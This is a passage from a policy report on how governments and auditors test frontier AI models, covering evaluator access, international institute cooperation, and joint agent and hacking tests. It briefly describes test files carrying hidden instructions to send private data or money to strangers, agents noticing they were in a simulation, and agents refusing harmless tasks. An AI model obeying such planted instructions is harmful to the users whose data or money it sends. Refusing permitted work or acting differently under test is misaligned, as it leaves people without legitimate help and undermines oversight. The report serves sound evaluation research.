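Evaluators with more access to a model miss fewer dangers, because prompting explores only a small part of what the model can do. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer one time in a thousand. An evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). With grey-box access, the evaluator can read the probability the model assigns to that word and find the 0.1% in one query. This works only for short, predictable answers. For longer tasks, further training can bring out abilities that prompts did not, and white-box methods have revealed dangerous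 behaviour that input-output tests missed.

More access and time also reduce false alarms. Suppose a company treats a 20% success rate as a warning and the model's true rate is 5%. In ten attempts, the model would succeed at least twice about 9% of the time, but in 100 attempts it would almost never succeed at least 20 times. Evaluators with more information can also check whether an apparent danger comes from how they set up the test.

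These benefits are plausible, but Charnock and colleagues base their levels on earlier research, company practice and discussions with experts. They don't measure how many more dangers an evaluator would find at AL3 than at AL1, so a regulator can't yet tell how much extra safety it would get for the extra risk.

The main risk is to security. An evaluator with grey-box access may be able to work out a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to words. White-box access could help someone reconstruct parts of the model. Evaluators also learn how to defeat safeguards, and those who work for several companies may carry technical knowledge from one to another. The attacks on METR's systems in 2026 show that criminals already target evaluators.

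Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let evaluators examine it through a controlled interface. It can also use temporary accounts, activity logs and on-site work, as companies in other industries do. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because a company can't take back a stolen copy of a model. Some of the more advanced technical protections are still too slow or cumbersome for routine use, and all of them take up the developer's staff time.

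Evaluators need time to use whatever access they get. AISI and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, compared with the Code's 20 working days. Charnock and colleagues warn that one kind of access can't simply replace another. For instance, reading a full set of internal documents is a poor way to find a backdoor.

A weakness of the Illinois audit is that SB 315 gives auditors access to "materials" but doesn't mention the model. An auditor could argue that testing the model was reasonably necessary, but the argument might fail. If it did, the auditor could have nearly as much information as at AL3 but less access to the model than at AL1.

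### Can auditors replace public experts?

In 2024, Convergence Analysis, a research group, argued that regulators lacked the staff, money and technical knowledge to develop thorough safety tests themselves, and called for more investment in third-party evaluation. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) argues that outside assessment is indispensable because outsiders bring independence and a wider range of methods.

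The weak point was the supply of outside evaluators. Convergence Analysis thought METR was arguably the only reputable outside group doing this kind of safety testing. The field has grown since then, and the AI Office selected 20 organisations for its July workshop, though an organisation could qualify through its writing on policy.

Demand could grow faster. Suppose that ten developers each release five models a year, that each model needs one evaluation for each of the EU's four specified risks, and that each evaluation takes four people 20 working days. The total is 16,000 working days, or about 73 full-time jobs. That would be a small profession, but it would equal almost three-quarters of AISI's staff. The evaluators would have to include specialists in biology, hacking and persuasion, all available when developers want to release their models.

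Private auditors have an advantage in recruitment. They can hire faster than a government department, they can pay more than the £145,000 available to most of AISI's staff, and they don't have to follow the EU's citizenship rule. This is a good reason to let them do much of the routine testing, but a weaker reason for governments to employ no experts, because private firms recruit from the same small pool and could make the public shortage worse.

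Under SB 315, the money for higher pay comes from the company under audit. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the findings, an auditor who reports a serious failure may lose next year's contract. The AI Evaluator Forum therefore asks for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Illinois could partly achieve this by adding audits to the costs it already recovers from developers and letting the agency choose the auditor. That would probably require a change in the law and an agency able to choose well.

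In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) write that to use companies' safety information, a government must be able to keep it secure, understand it, and act on it impartially, with adequate resources and legal authority. An auditor can help the government understand the information, but an official still has to notice if the auditor accepted a company's assurance without seeing the data. OpenAI once assured METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. Such an assurance is better than nothing, but nobody can check it without the results.

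A small public team could discourage auditors from cutting corners by repeating the most important test in a random sample of audits. If it repeated the test in one in five audits, an auditor would have a 33% chance of getting through five audits without a repeat (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The team would need engineers, computing power and access to the models. SB 315 gives Illinois officials no explicit right to test a model, so they would probably need the developer's consent to test unreleased ones.

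## Shared testing between countries: the international network of institutes

The Institute for Progress estimated that a "limited" American testing centre would cost $26m a year, and few governments will spend that much on testing models that foreign companies build. A country with less money can share the work with other countries, copy their tools or rely on their results, but none of these gives it a right to see an unreleased model.

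### Ten members and a new name

The main forum for this work is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, but members test Chinese models.

The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain also became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omits "safety", which Britain and the United States had already removed from the names of their own institutes. Two months later NIST wrote that the US centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the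 network's discussions.

Members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to decide what they want to measure, avoid tests that are too easy for the best models, and check automated scores against human ones. It covers only automated tests that others have already built. It does not cover agents, attacks on safeguards, uplift studies, assessment by specialists or the interpretation of results. A new tester could use it to get started, but would learn little from it about weapons or complex hacking tasks. Members plan to work on agents next.

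The French institute wrote a companion paper for evaluators with few resources. It advises them to ask first which decision a test could change, then to start with light tests and go deeper only if those find something.

### What the smaller institutes have

Canada set up its institute in November 2024 with C$50m over five years, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025). That is C$10m a year, less than a tenth of AISI's budget. If Canada spent it all on a testing team, it would pay for about 16 people at the Institute for Progress's full cost per employee.

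Canada relies on existing researchers. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) funds academics, and the National Research Council carries out projects for the government. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) puts CIFAR's awards under this programme at C$2.4m in 2025. The safety institute may now have more money, because it shares in commitments of over C$200m to four AI institutes, according to *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026). The safety institute specialises in synthetic content, such as faked voices and images that criminals use for impersonation and fraud.

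South Korea's institute belongs to a state electronics laboratory, ETRI, which lent it eight staff at its launch in November 2024. The institute planned to have 18 staff by January and eventually about 30, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. With 30, it would be about as large as the US centre. It has sections for policy and international work, evaluation, and basic research (Korea AI Safety Institute's *Organization*).

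Singapore does not appear to publish a budget or staff count for its institute. The institute's strengths are testing in several languages and testing whole AI products rather than the models inside them.

### Agents in nine languages

Both of Singapore's strengths were useful in the network's joint exercise on AI agents. Every member except the United States took part. Their main aim was to find out how to test agents, so they did not name the models they tested. The Australian Government first published *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* in July 2025, so the models were at least 17 months old by December 2026. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

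Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The team took tasks from public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten more about fraud. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. A third kind was harmless but easy to handle badly, such as a request to publish a list of posts, one of which contained a password.

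Each language had 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools, such as a fake email program. The institutes translated both from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Singapore ran all the main tests and sent the records to the other institutes, whose staff marked them in the languages they knew. Two AI judges marked the same records.

| Model | Role | Result, depending on language |
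|---|---|---|
| A, larger and closed | Agent | Passed 33% to 57% of tasks (average 46%) |
| B, smaller and open-weight | Agent | Passed 14% to 35% of tasks (average 23%) |
| C, large and closed | Judge | Disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks |
| D, smaller and open-weight | Judge | Disagreed with people on 23% to 41% of tasks |

The pass rates look alarming partly because they count incompetence as well as harmful behaviour. An agent failed if it carried out any of the harmful activity, but it could also fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The exercise also didn't clearly show whether safeguards are weaker in other languages. Agents did slightly better in English overall, but only because of Model A.

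The AI judges were usually more lenient than people, and in one task both classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. They disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An institute with no Telugu reader would therefore be relying on AI marks in one of the languages where they are least reliable.

Human marking is feasible if countries share it. Testing two agents on 156 tasks produces 312 records per language. If each record takes ten minutes to mark, one person could mark them all in 52 hours. AISI would struggle to employ fluent readers of all nine languages for an occasional week's work, but Canada could supply people who read Farsi and Telugu.

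### What went wrong

Translating the tools caused more trouble than translating the tasks. Sometimes a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool that had to look it up, so the tool failed. Other tools were unrealistic. For example, a simulated search of the code-sharing site GitHub did not accept the usual search commands, which the agents kept trying. Some agents noticed that they were in a simulation. One made up an identity for an official application and then advised the user to use such simulations ethically.

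Annotators also disagreed about what counted as harm. Sending a patient's data to a doctor might be a leak or exactly what the patient wanted. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on the right answer to each ambiguous task before testing starts, and judging every step the agent took, because an agent may try something dangerous and fail. The testers also ran each combination of model and language only once. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so small differences between languages could be due to chance.

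### One set of hacking tests, three institutes

AISI led the strand on cybersecurity. It ran tests with the EU's AI Office and Australia, while Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. The testers gave two open-weight models ten attempts at each task in two public sets of capture-the-flag problems, Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79). They used a version of Cybench that the US centre had built, although the United States did not take part. Then they changed one setting at a time to see which settings affected the score.

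The choice of benchmark mattered most. Changing the instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect in the main analysis, partly because the agents worked around a missing tool. Making the output more random worsened one model's performance and did not affect the other's.

Extra computing brought little benefit beyond 1 million tokens in the earlier tests, but in AISI's 2026 tests, newer models solved some tasks only with tens of millions. A country that had adopted 1 million tokens as its standard in 2025 would now badly underestimate what the best models can do.

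Reading the records kept testers from wrongly blaming the token limit for one model's failures on Cybench. The model had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts, but doubling the limit hardly helped because the model kept repeating plans that had already failed.

The records also revealed faults in the tests. The instructions for one Intercode task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four failures in ten attempts. In another task, both models failed all ten attempts, apparently because the agent could not download a file it needed. An automated scan found problems with internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 hardest Intercode tasks and in very few of the easy ones. Some of those tasks may have looked hard mainly because the agents were offline. Open internet access would fix that, but AISI's accident in July 2026 shows the danger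 of providing it.

### Kimi K3: a joint test in a week

Britain and the United States also test models together outside the network's exercises. Their April 2024 agreement covered joint tests, staff transfers and shared access to models, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. Late that year, the two countries jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

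In July 2026 they tested Kimi K3, a model released on 16 July by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) published the joint results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for making the model available to download. Defenders therefore had a short warning about a model that anyone would soon be able to run.

The institutes tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks on flaws in the software that runs code in Chrome, and on The Last Ones, AISI's cyber range. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The most serious outcome in ExploitBench is gaining the ability to run one's own code on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the best models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5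 for the best American models.

It also completed the whole simulated attack once in ten runs, which gives a 95% interval of 0.3% to 45% for its success rate. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes called the assessment preliminary because the way Moonshot's model was hosted limited them to a few tests. AISI planned a fuller assessment after the model became available to download.

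A joint test like this lets each side use the other's tools and makes it harder to dismiss the findings as American advocacy against a Chinese competitor. Smaller institutes can also repeat much of the work once the model can be downloaded. According to UK AISI, two leading open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute that tested only open-weight models would therefore be months behind the frontier, although it would still be testing models that criminals can download.

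### Agreements with Germany and Australia

Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, said AISI's tests of Mythos Preview in April 2026 had made other governments keen to learn from the institute (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Britain signed a memorandum with Australia on 25 May and issued a joint statement with Germany on 30 June.

The Australian memorandum covers information about new capabilities, testing methods and joint research, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Australia was still setting up its institute at the time. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds that staff may move between the two institutes. This is probably the most valuable part for a new team, because much of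 the skill in elicitation comes from practice.

In the *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, published by the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, the two countries promise to exchange knowledge and expertise and to align their research priorities more closely. Unlike the 2024 American agreement, the statement does not mention sharing access to models.

That omission matters because Germany has little capacity of its own yet. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the government decided on 8 June to create the institute, more than two years after promising to support such bodies. Most proposals would give it €60m to €75m a year or more, similar to AISI's budget. For now it draws on staff at the federal cybersecurity office and the Federal Network Agency, which helps to enforce the AI Act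 in Germany. Developers may hesitate to show an unreleased model to an institute that shares staff with a regulator. Until the institute is fully built, Pralle and colleagues write, Germany will depend substantially on what foreign partners choose to share.

### Rules in twenty middle powers

Most countries in this position also have weak laws to back up their testers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* examined places, including the EU as a whole, that host no frontier developer but still influence how people use AI. It looked for rules on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, banning certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents.

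Sixteen of the twenty had rules in at least three areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the twenty legally required developers to evaluate their models. Bans covered uses of AI nearly four times as often as system capabilities, so officials mostly have to wait for harm. About four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates older than general-purpose AI, and almost none of the evaluation bodies could act on what they found.

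The study also describes a sceptical argument by the writer Anton Leicht that middle powers cannot realistically constrain frontier developers and should concentrate on domestic use of AI. If Leicht is right, the network's work on fraud in Kiswahili or Telugu may be more useful to its smaller members than another general hacking test. But a country that wants to prepare its banks or hospitals for an attack still needs to know what the newest models can do, and it cannot learn that from rules on domestic use.

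### What partners cannot share

Developers give access to one government at a time. If its agreement with the company allows it, AISI can tell a partner what it found in an unreleased model, but the partner usually can't run its own test. The American order of June 2026 against foreign users of two Anthropic models showed that even close allies can lose access.

Secrecy is another barrier to shared testing. The joint exercise covered fraud, data leaks and publicly available hacking problems, which ten governments can safely discuss. Detailed tests for nuclear or biological weapons are harder to share. The Canadian institute argues for openness about evaluations but would withhold sensitive test questions and methods of defeating safeguards. A small country may therefore receive a warning about a weapons risk without the evidence needed to check it.

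*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that the network's coordinating role is "increasingly nominal" because the United States withdrew from joint testing. This was a fair description of the agent exercise. The later Kimi K3 assessment shows that the United States will still test jointly with Britain, though a two-country test does little for the other eight members. The network's main product in 2026 was guidance, which required less cooperation than a joint test would have.

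Governments are looking for stronger cooperation. In September 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to foreign counterparts about a new AI safety organisation (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). In October, Canada and Britain renewed their partnership on AI security (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026).

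Any such body could usefully share news of incidents, which would not require access to models. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, used public information to assess 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Cross-border exchange of risk information was also among the clearest gaps.
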